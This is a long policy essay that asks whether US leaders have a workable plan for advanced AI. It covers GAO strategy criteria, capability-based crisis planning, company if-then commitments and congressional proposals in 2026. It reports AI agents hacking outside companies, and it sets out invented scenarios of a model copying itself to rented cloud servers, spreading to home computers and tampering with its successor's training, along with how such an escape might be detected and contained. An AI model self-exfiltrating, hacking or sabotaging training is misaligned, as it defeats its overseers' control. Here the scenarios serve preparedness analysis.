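# Do American political leaders have a credible plan for advanced AI?

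## The claim that Washington has no plan

American presidents, legislators and officials describe advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as transformative, and some call it dangerous. Critics in both parties say these leaders offer few concrete steps for managing it. The critics have in mind presidents and their senior staff, members of Congress, agency heads, governors, and serious candidates for those offices. "Advanced AI" covers the most capable general systems companies now build and the more capable ones they expect to build next. A credible plan would be specific enough to carry out and have enough power, money and commitment behind it to make that likely.

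Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of that work. That term has become confusing because Donald Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. A White House body with "Super Intelligence" in its name therefore deals with AI in general, while a bill to ban superintelligence covers only AI far more capable than people. Loss of control, the danger that most worries many of the critics, means an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it, who have no easy way to regain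 control.

The question became pressing in 2026. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) recounts that in July OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) hacked outside companies, and that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers then signed a letter urging the industry to slow down. Trump and six chief executives signed a voluntary accord in September. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as a new chance for them to write rules.

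### Klein and Buchanan, March 2025

The complaint is older. In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein (2025) interviewed Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in Joe Biden's White House, in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*. Klein began by saying that many people from AI companies and government had told him AGI would arrive within two or three years, during Trump's second term, and he believed them. Buchanan dislikes the term AGI but expected something close to it on about the same schedule.

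Klein and Buchanan discussed hacking, spying, chips and jobs. Late in the conversation, Klein complained that people tell him perhaps the most transformative technology in human history is about to arrive, but when he asks what to do about it, "things get a little hazy". According to Buchanan, the Biden administration had kept nearly everything voluntary and had required only that the leading companies share their safety test results. Klein asked whether the policy debate was about anything at all, apart from export controls on chips.

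Buchanan answered that a government ought to understand a measure before taking it. He said someone can conclude from the trend lines that the technology is coming soon and still lack a "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He pointed to two pieces of groundwork. He thought controls on selling advanced chips to China were a good step under almost any forecast, and one the government could take early. The other was the AI Safety Institute, which the administration had set up in the Commerce Department. It studied cyber, biological and accident risks and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but companies' participation was voluntary. (The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, later in 2025.) Buchanan did not claim to know the right answers for 2027, but he listed decisions his successors would face. They would have to decide whether to restrict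 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether to make the voluntary tests mandatory, and which safeguards to keep on military AI.

This is a reasonable defence of waiting on safety rules, at least for early 2025, but it works less well for jobs. Earlier in the interview, Klein had asked what options the White House had drawn up in case AI put large numbers of people out of work. Buchanan said that anything robust would need Congress, which was "not in the cards", so it had been more of an intellectual exercise. Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises. Buchanan's defence on safety was that nobody yet knew enough to choose a policy, but on jobs he mainly cited the lack of votes, which would not have stopped anyone from drafting a proposal for later use.

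Klein had trouble with the question too. A few days later, in *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) asked him how the federal government should prepare for AGI. Klein said that it should first decide what it wanted AI to do, then clear bottlenecks such as testing new drugs, and give managers more freedom to hire and fire. Most of his answer was about getting the benefits of AI, with little about the dangers he had raised with Buchanan. Timothy B. Lee (2025), a journalist who used to work for Klein, took up the interview the following week in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. In his subtitle, Lee notes that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously and asks what that would mean, and the "nobody" in his title is broad enough to include those people.

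### The complaint from right and left

By May 2026 Buchanan was making the complaint himself. He and Dean Ball, a former AI policy adviser in Trump's White House, published *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026) in the New York Times. The essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation also carries, argues that the country "lacks a strong plan" against the dangers of AI. According to AI Law Wiki's *News-Ball-Buchanan-Bipartisan-AI-Security-May-2026* (2026), they proposed tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits for frontier models. Two measures are well short of 14 points, but mandatory audits would settle one of the questions that Buchanan had left to his successors a year earlier.

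Other critics on the right wanted something different. Yusuf Mahmood's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump, praised the administration for speeding up American AI and rejected what he called "safetyism", but concluded that the country was not prepared to keep dangerous capabilities from its adversaries or to cope with them at home. The strategy it proposes includes independent government testing of frontier models, protection of the AI supply chain from theft, and plans of action for AI-enabled cyber and bioweapons crises. In August Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute complained of "arbitrary ad hoc governance", no guidance from Congress and 1,800 state bills, in a Washington Post item that appears as R Street Institute's *Washington's strategy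 to fight the threat of Chinese AI is still missing* (2026). Part of his complaint is that too many people are trying to make the rules.

*Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, from the centre-left newsletter Slow Boring, criticised Vice President JD Vance for an "abstract, high-level take" on AI and work. Asked how people would respond to feeling obsolete, Vance said that technology tends to make workers more productive and that bank tellers had survived the cash machine. The article replied that teller employment peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. It then proposed taxes on pollution and traffic congestion, but admitted that these ideas were ten or fifteen years old and not good enough.

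From further left, AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of inevitable AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the effects of existing AI, and that the Biden and Trump administrations both used investment, executive authority and inaction to push American companies ahead. On this account, Washington does have a policy, which is to help the industry. Criticism from critics as far apart as Mahmood and AI Now shows that dissatisfaction with Washington is widespread, but it gives very little indication of what a better plan would contain.

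Some people reject the complaint. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Klein was far too certain that AGI was imminent, though he agreed it would matter a great deal when it came. If he is right about the timing, the lack of a plan for AGI is easier to excuse. His argument is much less relevant to the hacking of July 2026, which happened whether or not the systems involved count as AGI. Townhall defends the administration by arguing that a voluntary accord developers helped to shape is better than years of rule-making by agencies that move far more slowly than the technology. Others argue that flexibility is better than any fixed plan. These last two arguments favor a particular way of governing, and anyone assessing the complaint has to allow that a leader may have chosen not to regulate.

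### Three claims that people run together

"Washington has no plan" can mean that leaders have made no proposals, that their proposals are too vague to carry out, or that the proposals are specific but could not become law or be enforced. Evidence that settles one of these claims often has no bearing on the others.

The claim that Washington has no proposals at all is false, since there were many by the end of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Tom's Hardware reports that anyone who develops it would face a 20-year prison sentence. According to AP, the leading ideas in Congress include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a "kill switch" that would let certain companies stop their own systems. The claim can hold only for a particular leader or a particular danger.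 If Buchanan's account is complete, it was roughly true that the Biden White House had no plan for mass job loss.

Vagueness takes longer to establish, because somebody has to read the documents. A useful test is whether the official who received each one would know what to do, when, and under which law. Vance's answer about bank tellers specifies none of these. Jay Clayton's job is harder to judge. He heads the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, and Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* quotes his duty to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". That names a person and a task, which is more than a speech does, but the task is to write plans, and those plans will have to be judged themselves. Some may be classified, which would make them hard for outsiders to distinguish from no plan at all, though a plan usually needs staff, money and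 rehearsals, which are harder to hide completely.

Whether a specific proposal could pass can be judged from its co-sponsors, committee votes and what the president says he will sign. In the autumn of 2026 these signs were poor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found consensus elusive and Trump opposed to regulation, and Naomi Nix's *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (2026) reported little agreement among lawmakers on what to do. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a weak one about electricity costs. A bill could still pass in 2027. Enforcing it would also depend on state capacity, meaning the staff, skill, money, information and legal power that a government has to carry out what it decides. A law requiring audits, for example,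 would do little if nobody in government could judge their quality. In November 2025, before the incidents of 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, judged that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up" (CNAS, 2025).

The last two tests conflict somewhat. Loose wording attracts votes because each side can interpret it as it likes, while every detail that makes a bill easier to carry out gives somebody a reason to oppose it. Critics who demand specifics and then call a proposal politically hopeless may be right on both counts, but a leader cannot always fix one fault without making the other worse.

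### Who can do what, and who can undo it

Whether a proposal could take effect, and for how long, depends heavily on the legal instrument behind it.

The president can move fastest. An executive order tells federal agencies how to use powers they already have, and a national security memorandum does much the same for defence and intelligence. Neither makes new law. Biden's AI order of October 2023 could require companies to hand over safety-test results only because it drew on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950. Trump repealed that order with a signature when he returned to office in January 2025. A new president can revoke any of these directives but may leave some in place. Another Biden order, meant to speed up power and permits for data centres, was still in force when Buchanan spoke to Klein that March. A president can also ask companies for promises, as Trump did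 in September 2026. That takes no vote, but a company that breaks its promise does not break the law by doing so.

Agencies write regulations, which bind companies directly but only within limits Congress has set. An agency normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons for the final version. Companies can then challenge the regulation in court. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which makes it riskier to extend an old law to a new technology. A later administration generally has to follow the same slow procedure to repeal a regulation. Export controls are the important exception. Congress freed them from most of these steps, so the Commerce Department can tighten or loosen the chip rules quickly.

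Only Congress can create an agency with new powers, appropriate money, or impose a duty on AI developers that no existing statute supports. A bill needs a majority in both chambers, in practice 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override his veto. Repealing a statute takes the same votes, which makes statutes durable. The November election did little to change what can pass. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump, who according to AP has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, can veto bills until January 2029.

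States can act without any of these people. A state legislature can regulate companies that do business in the state, and its laws stay in force when a new president takes office. It has no authority over exports, the armed forces or treaties with China, and federal law can override its laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Under "floor preemption," Congress sets a minimum standard and leaves stricter state laws in force, while a broader version overrides those laws too. A president cannot preempt state laws by order alone, since preemption requires a statute or an agency acting under one. AP reports that by December 2026 lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal AI rules should override state rules. Until they do, a developer that complies with a strict state law cannot know whether Congress will replace that law with a federal standard or override it without setting one.

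## What would count as a real plan

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration published seven national strategies that dealt wholly or partly with terrorism. A House subcommittee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, what an effective national strategy should contain and how these seven compared. Randall Yim (2004), in *Combating Terrorism*, replied for GAO that there was no agreed standard. GAO had therefore drawn up its own from statutes, the reports of national commissions and writing on management. It listed six characteristics:

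- purpose, scope and methodology: why the strategy exists, what it covers and how its authors developed it
- problem definition and risk assessment: which threats it addresses and how serious they are
- goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures: what it should achieve, by what steps and when, and how anyone will measure progress
- resources, investments and risk management: what it will cost, where the money will come from and where spending would reduce risk most
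- organizational roles, responsibilities and coordination: who will do the work and how they will work together
- integration and implementation: how it fits with other strategies and with the plans of the agencies and states that have to carry it out

The seven strategies did best at describing the problem. All set goals, but none fully covered resources or implementation, and three had nothing on resources. GAO also graded generously, giving full credit on a characteristic to any strategy that mentioned every element of it, even without much detail.

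Yim called strategies starting points, and he did not treat a thin one as proof that nothing was happening. He noted that two presidential directives of December 2003 had supplied some of the missing priorities, milestones and responsibilities. It would be unfair to judge a strategy without the directives and agency plans that follow it.

GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* later applied the six characteristics to the government's plans for pandemic flu. GAO does not appear to have applied them to a national AI strategy. A framework in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published that May, is for assessing American competitiveness. The closest thing is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which audited nine Pentagon AI strategies and plans using a related list of ten items. All nine documents had goals, but none fully described the resources or the risks. Four left out resources entirely,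 and five left out risk.

Seven of the nine fully covered roles and responsibilities, but a strategy can apparently do that while the people in those roles are still working out who is responsible for what. GAO still recommended that the Pentagon issue guidance defining who does what when the military services work together on AI, and the Pentagon agreed. By August 2026, GAO had closed its other six recommendations, but officials were still working on this one and expected to finish in April 2027, five years after the audit.

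### Fantasy documents

A plan can also be detailed but useless. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls some disaster plans "fantasy documents". They have no chance of working, but they reassure the public, and the organization that wrote them, that somebody is in control.

One of his examples is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which Guillén (2001) describes in a review of the book. Postal officials had worked out the lines of command, the available transport, and who would replace whom if someone died, so the plan would probably have scored well with GAO on roles and responsibilities. But when a congressional committee examined it in the early 1980s, members asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

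The oil industry's plans in Alaska were more dangerous because people might have relied on them. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, an essay from the time of the BP oil spill, Clarke recalls that the industry claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons. Its documents traced what would happen to 4,000 barrels. Skimmers would collect 1,000, another 1,000 would disperse, and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, leaving only 100 barrels, or 2.5 percent, to disperse naturally. According to Clarke, nobody had ever recovered even 20 percent of a spill on open water. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, and applied them to an enormous spill. Government officials approved the plans without requiring realistic tests.

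This plan was precise, accounting for the oil almost barrel by barrel, so precision is weak evidence that anyone could carry a plan out. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to assume that a procedure that works against an ordinary computer virus will also work against a model that can change its behavior when people try to remove it.

According to Guillén, Clarke traces fantasy documents to conflicts among companies, regulators, courts, protest groups and others who all want something in writing, rather than simply to deceit by people at the top. Guillén suspects that the documents do harm because people who believe a good plan exists become less watchful, though he finds Clarke undecided on this. Clarke also describes disasters that realistic planning made less severe, so his work is not an argument against all planning.

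### Working out what a government must be able to do

The Alaskan planners could have looked up earlier spills, but nobody has comparable records for a severe AI crisis, which makes it harder to say what a realistic plan would involve. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes working out what a government would need to be able to do across many possible crises, without guessing which is most likely. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm and prepare for those at the top, but the paper argues that this fails for AI because expert forecasts differ so widely.

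The federal government has planned this way before. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security published its Target Capabilities List, a catalogue of what the country would need to do in an emergency. It derived the list from 15 National Planning Scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list. The scenarios also stayed the same long after the threats had changed.

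To avoid that bias, the paper chooses its scenarios by a rule. It considers four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber threats. For each class it sets three questions with two possible answers each, which it calls axes, and looks for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. Planners who follow this rule can't simply write eight versions of the same scenario. For loss of control, the questions are whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. For biological threats, they are whether somebody intends the outcome, whether that person has authority to use the AI for this purpose, and again how concentrated access is.

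They define a capability as a function applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "compute", for instance, means cutting off the computers on which an AI runs. The full list has 65 capabilities. Raters take each one through each scenario and begin with three yes-or-no questions, or gates:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in time, without having prepared for it?
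- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute?

Raters then score effectiveness (E) and externalities (X) from 1 to 3. For effectiveness, 1 means the outcome is no different from doing nothing, and 3 means the measure changes the course of the crisis. Externalities are the burdens and harms of the measure itself. Here 1 means it takes only money and effort, and 3 means it does severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger. Raters write down their reasons before their scores. They judge each capability at the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know it should act and could reach the target.

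A decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without doing severe damage:

no-regret count = number of scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

A government with other aims can apply a different rule to the same ratings. "Decisive-only" counts scenarios with E = 3 and X ≤ 2, so a capability has to stop the crisis or turn it around. "Do-no-harm" requires E ≥ 2 and X = 1. "Load-bearing" requires N = 1 and E ≥ 2, which picks out capabilities that nothing else can replace. "Worst-case" applies the same condition as "load-bearing", but only to scenarios that threaten humanity's existence.

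The scenarios and scores in this example are invented, not taken from the paper. A government is comparing two capabilities. "Coordinate" means bringing agencies and companies together under a single lead within hours. "Cut off" means ordering cloud companies, which rent out computers, to switch machines off.

| Invented scenario | Coordinate | Cut off |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to computers rented from one cloud company | A = 1, E = 2, X = 1: counts | A = 1, E = 3, X = 2: counts |
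| A model spreads across thousands of home computers | A = 1, E = 2, X = 1: counts | A = 0: does not count |
| A model tampers with the training of its successor on its developer's own machines | A = 1, E = 1, X = 1: does not count | A = 0: does not count |
| Faulty AI agents shut down power stations from cloud servers that also run distant hospitals | A = 1, E = 2, X = 1: counts | A = 1, E = 3, X = 3: does not count |
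| No-regret count | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Coordination scores only 1 for effectiveness in the tampering scenario because the developer restores a clean copy before officials can help. Cutting off the servers in the power-station scenario would work, but it would also take hospitals offline that the faulty agents had not touched. Coordination easily leads the no-regret count, but the decisive-only rule reverses the order, with no scenarios for coordination and one for cutting off servers. A government that relied only on coordination would have no way to stop the model on the rented computers.

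The paper's pilot produced a similar pattern. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. Under the decisive-only rule, however, containing an AI system already in use ranked highest, qualifying in 32 percent of scenarios, while mobilizing institutions qualified in only 4 percent.

The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and judged that all but one of the 13 needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 with no substitute for any of them, so lacking even one could make the whole response fail. The team also measured the share of each threat class's demands that a government could not improvise. It put this share at 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power, but only 38 percent for biological threats and 36 percent for cyber threats, where existing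 institutions can already meet part of the need.

These numbers are weak evidence, and the authors treat them as tentative. They chose the scenarios and did the rating themselves, and where several scenarios fitted one combination, they took the more severe. Rating the other 52 capabilities could change the ranking. They also assumed a generic, competent government and did not examine the American one, so the pilot is evidence of what a government would need but not of what Washington has. In one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the rated capabilities was indispensable. The authors suggest that their list may have a gap or that the problem may not be the kind of emergency they were planning for. The same doubt would apply to mass job loss.

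### What company thresholds leave to government

AI companies use if-then commitments to prepare for events whose timing they cannot predict. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach, describes it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if they are not ready. In his main example, the capability is guiding a malicious user well enough to give that user a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

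People who disagree about when, or whether, such a model will arrive can accept the same commitment, because it requires safeguards only once the model arrives and little more than some testing before then.

It is hard to know when the "if" has come true. Ideally, testers would ask people with no expertise to make a weapon using the model, then compare their results with those of a group working without it. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so developers rely on easier tests, such as questions about biology. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when the tests show that the model is close to having the capability.

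Anthropic's experience shows how hard this is in practice. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The policy led the company to turn on stricter protections against misuse and theft for its more capable models in May 2025, but on February 24, 2026, the company replaced the policy with a substantially different one.

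Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing them did not show the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company added that federal action on safety had been slow and that one developer acting alone might find the safeguards for future models impossible to achieve.

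Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it promises to stay in line with the measures where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

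A company with competitors has an obvious interest in making this argument, though that does not make it wrong. Anthropic could withdraw its promise by publishing a new document, and the promise gave officials no power to object.

Even if the company kept its commitment perfectly, most of the government's work would remain undone. When a model crosses a company's threshold, the company improves its filters and security. The Commerce Department does not learn from this whom to send, and nobody gains the power to make a rival take the same precautions. Mengesha and colleagues say the government's role is to verify, to compel, and to receive reports and act on them. They add that companies' published thresholds differ substantially, and that there is no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. Anthropic itself now says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if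 third parties oversaw all the relevant developers.

### Seven tests

The seven tests below combine parts of GAO's list, Clarke's case studies, Karnofsky's commitments and the capability method to compare American plans on AI. No agency uses these tests, and someone else could reasonably draw up a different list.

| Test | A plan passes if |
|---|---|
| Trigger | it specifies the event or finding that sets it in motion |
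| Owner | one named official or office is in charge, and the others involved know it |
| Legal authority | existing law lets the owner do what the plan requires |
| People and money | the owner has the skilled staff and the funds to do it |
| Means of checking | the government can find out whether the trigger has occurred, and whether companies and agencies have done their part, without relying only on their word |
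| Rehearsal | the people who would carry it out have practised it under realistic conditions and fixed what went wrong |
| Survival | it would probably stay in force after a change of government |

The trigger comes from if-then commitments. The owner, the people and the money come from GAO's characteristics, as does part of the means of checking, through performance measures. GAO's list gives little attention to legal authority, but Mengesha and colleagues ask for it directly, and an official would need it to give a company an order. Rehearsal is the remedy for fantasy documents, since a realistic drill on open water would have quickly exposed the Alaskan plan. The survival test is included because Trump repealed Biden's AI order in January 2025.

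A count of the tests a plan passes would be misleading because some failures are harder to fix than others. An administration can fix a lack of rehearsal in a few months, while supplying missing legal authority may take an act of Congress. Some tests also suit only certain kinds of evidence. It is fair to fault a law for creating a new duty without funding its enforcement, but not to fault a campaign speech for lacking a budget.

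The tests also don't measure whether a plan is wise, only whether officials could carry it out, which is what the critics say is missing. A plan to build superintelligence as fast as possible and a plan to ban it could both pass all seven tests.

### A model on rented computers

Mengesha and colleagues mention a case in which an unreleased model copies itself to computers rented from a cloud company. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need, but they don't answer these questions for the United States. The case helps show what each test requires.

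The developer might notice first, if its security staff saw a very large file leaving its network. The cloud company might notice a new customer using a great deal of computing power and paying in an unusual way. Federal officials would probably see nothing until one of the companies told them. The plan therefore has to start with a report, and it has to specify who must report, to which office, how soon and on how much evidence. If the office waits for proof, the copies may have moved elsewhere, but if it acts on every strange account, its staff will spend their time on false alarms. The office also needs a way to investigate for itself, because the developer has reasons to hope that the alarm is false.

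Several bodies could then claim to be in charge: CAISI, which tests advanced models; the FBI, which investigates computer crime; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies defend their networks; and the White House's Super Intelligence Force. To pass the owner test, a plan has to put one of them in charge before the crisis. Mengesha and colleagues recommend choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, and finding out which contacts the government already has at AI developers, suppliers and allied regulators. Both steps would cost little. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that officials built networks of contacts during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID, although they needed them from the start.

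Stopping the model may not require legal authority. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer under its own contract, so a phone call might be enough. Legal authority matters when the company refuses, or when it cannot tell which customer is the model and would have to shut down many innocent ones and face lawsuits. It also matters when the computers are abroad, where an American order may have no force. A plan that covers only a cooperative American company with one suspicious account has the same fault as the Alaskan plan for small spills.

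The owner would also need technicians who can recognize a running copy of the model, and most people with that skill work for the companies. Somebody would have to confirm that no copies remained, which is harder than finding the first one. A rehearsal with a developer and a cloud company would show how many hours pass between the first alarm and the shutdown, and whether the people needed can be reached on a weekend. If the arrangement rests on a presidential memorandum, the next president can drop it without giving the cloud companies a new contact.

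One missing part of a plan can make the others ineffective. Whoever is responsible for the plan needs authority to do more than make requests, and technicians to identify which machines to switch off.

### The case for keeping plans loose

Some people would say this is the wrong way to prepare. Buchanan told Klein that a government should understand a measure before taking it, and the record of detailed planning partly supports him. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. When COVID arrived, people without symptoms spread it, which the preparations for flu had not allowed for.

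AI changes faster than diseases do. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. Less than three years later they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own, and the company no longer trusted its fixed thresholds to give clear results. Anthropic could rewrite its policy in a day. If Congress had put the same thresholds into a statute, they might well still be law, because repealing a statute takes votes that are hard to get, even when the statute is mistaken. On this view, a bad plan could do more harm if it passed the survival test.

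Another problem with fixed triggers is that people may disagree about where to set them. Mengesha and colleagues note that in climate negotiations, disagreement over where a dangerous threshold lies can block action by everyone, and they expect the same with AI. Guillén also worries that fixed triggers could create false confidence.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually over decades, as electricity did. They recommend resilience, the general ability to withstand and recover from shocks, rather than drastic measures aimed at superintelligence. One such measure, limiting advanced AI to a few developers, could concentrate power and leave society more fragile. Ordinary precautions are useful whoever is right about AI. Well-maintained software resists both human and AI hackers, and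 good disease monitoring helps whether or not AI was used to design the germ.

Planning by capability does not depend on prediction, so much of this argument does not apply to it. Officials can work out who could reach the cloud companies at night without knowing which model will escape or when. Researchers call the general approach decision making under deep uncertainty. Planners choose measures that do reasonably well across many futures, watch for agreed signs of change, and revise the plan when those signs appear. American defense planners, financial supervisors and Dutch flood engineers already work this way, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. A later official review of Britain's risk planning recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

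Resilience also seems to work better against some dangers than others. In the pilot, existing institutions could handle a fair part of the biological and cyber scenarios, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope, but they did much worse on loss of control. The only capabilities that existential scenarios required and lesser global catastrophes did not were those for containing AI systems and the computers and infrastructure they run on. Better hospitals and safer software do not give anyone the power to shut down a cloud account. The pilot rated only 13 capabilities, so this is a hint at most, but it fits the case of the rented computers.

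The paper presenting the method says it shows what a government should be able to do, but not when to spend money on an ability it may never use. Someone still has to judge the timing, and Buchanan's caution applies to that judgment as much as ever.

The case for flexibility therefore concerns only two of the seven tests, trigger and survival. An official who improvises still needs to be in charge and to have legal power, trained staff, reliable information and some practice, and probably needs these more than one following a set plan. Compromise is possible even on the two disputed tests. A trigger can be an observed event, such as a model running on computers its developer does not control, which is easier to agree on than a forecast of what the model might do. Congress could also write an office and its powers into law and let that office revise the thresholds every year.

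## What political leaders say they would do

Campaign speeches, interviews and social media posts show what leaders have noticed and which positions they will take in public. They are poor evidence of competence or private preparation. A senator who speaks only in slogans may have good staff and a half-written bill, and a candidate with a detailed platform may have copied it from an advocacy group. Of the seven tests, public statements bear mainly on trigger, owner and legal authority, and candidates are not expected to have rehearsed what they promise.

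### Democrats before the election

In August 2026, less than three months before the midterm elections, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* argued that the Democratic Party had given voters almost no idea what it would do about AI. At a dinner in May, the columnist had asked Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts what Democrats would do differently, even something small, if they won control of Congress. Markey replied that they would hold hearings. Shortly before that, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a former venture capitalist, had said at an Axios event that lawmakers badly needed "the AI community" to help them work out what to do.

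Markey already had a detailed bill, the AI Civil Rights Act, which MeriTalk's *AI Civil Rights Act Returns as GOP Weighs Another Moratorium* describes. Developers would have to evaluate certain systems for harm before releasing them and pay for a full independent audit if harm seemed plausible. But the bill deals with biased algorithms in areas such as hiring, health care and criminal justice, and it would do little about a model that escapes its developer. His answer at dinner is therefore better evidence of what his party had agreed on than of what he had thought through.

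Hearings would give the government some means of checking on AI companies. Although a majority in either chamber cannot enact a bill that Trump opposes, it can compel testimony without his signature. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar of Texas wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five companies to describe their security practices and to report cases in which their AI tools did things their designers had not intended. Democrats were in the minority then and could not compel answers, but from January they can issue subpoenas. However, a committee usually gets its answers long after the event and cannot order anyone to switch off a model.

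Warner's remark is more worrying because he knows the technology industry better than most senators, though he was at least frank about how little expertise Congress has. How worrying it is depends on whether "the AI community" includes independent researchers or consists mainly of the companies Congress would regulate.

Democrats had faced this complaint before. In April 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced an effort to "get ahead of" AI with comprehensive legislation. Within about a month, an anonymous participant from a civil-society group said of his office, "They seem to have pretty much nothing," according to Fast Company's *Chuck Schumer's effort to 'get ahead of' AI*. This was only one person's view, very early in the process. But in November 2026, when Schumer was about to become majority leader again, the AI-related priority he mentioned at a Washington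 event was protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers.

### Democrats after the election

The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that the Democrats' agenda should begin with "a pause on advanced AI development", regulation of the industry and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, reposted this with the word "Yes!", MeriTalk reports. Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a permanent ban, said in early December that the country should treat AI development as a national emergency, according to AP. If he meant this literally, Trump, as president, would have to declare the emergency, and someone would still have to choose which emergency powers to use.

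A pause would require officials to decide at once which of the models that companies are building now count as advanced. Because nobody has built superintelligence, a ban on it would require a way to tell beforehand that a training run was likely to produce it. Some advocates see a pause mainly as a way to gain time. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, a group that launched a campaign in December modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. He told AP that a halt to frontier development would let a slow-moving Congress write good legislation. On that argument, Congress would still have to come up with a plan during the pause.

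Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA decides whether a company may sell a new drug, but it also inspects factories and acts against unsafe products already on sale, so the comparison doesn't settle whether AI models would need the agency's approval before release. If the agency could only inspect and penalize companies, it would often act after harm had occurred, when requiring approval could have stopped a dangerous model from being released.

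Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts plans a bill that would require independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and a second bill to clarify when companies are liable for what their systems do. Manny Rutinel, newly elected to the House from Colorado, favors independent reviews before major releases, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reports of serious safety incidents. His reporting requirement would provide the first step in the case of the model on rented computers.

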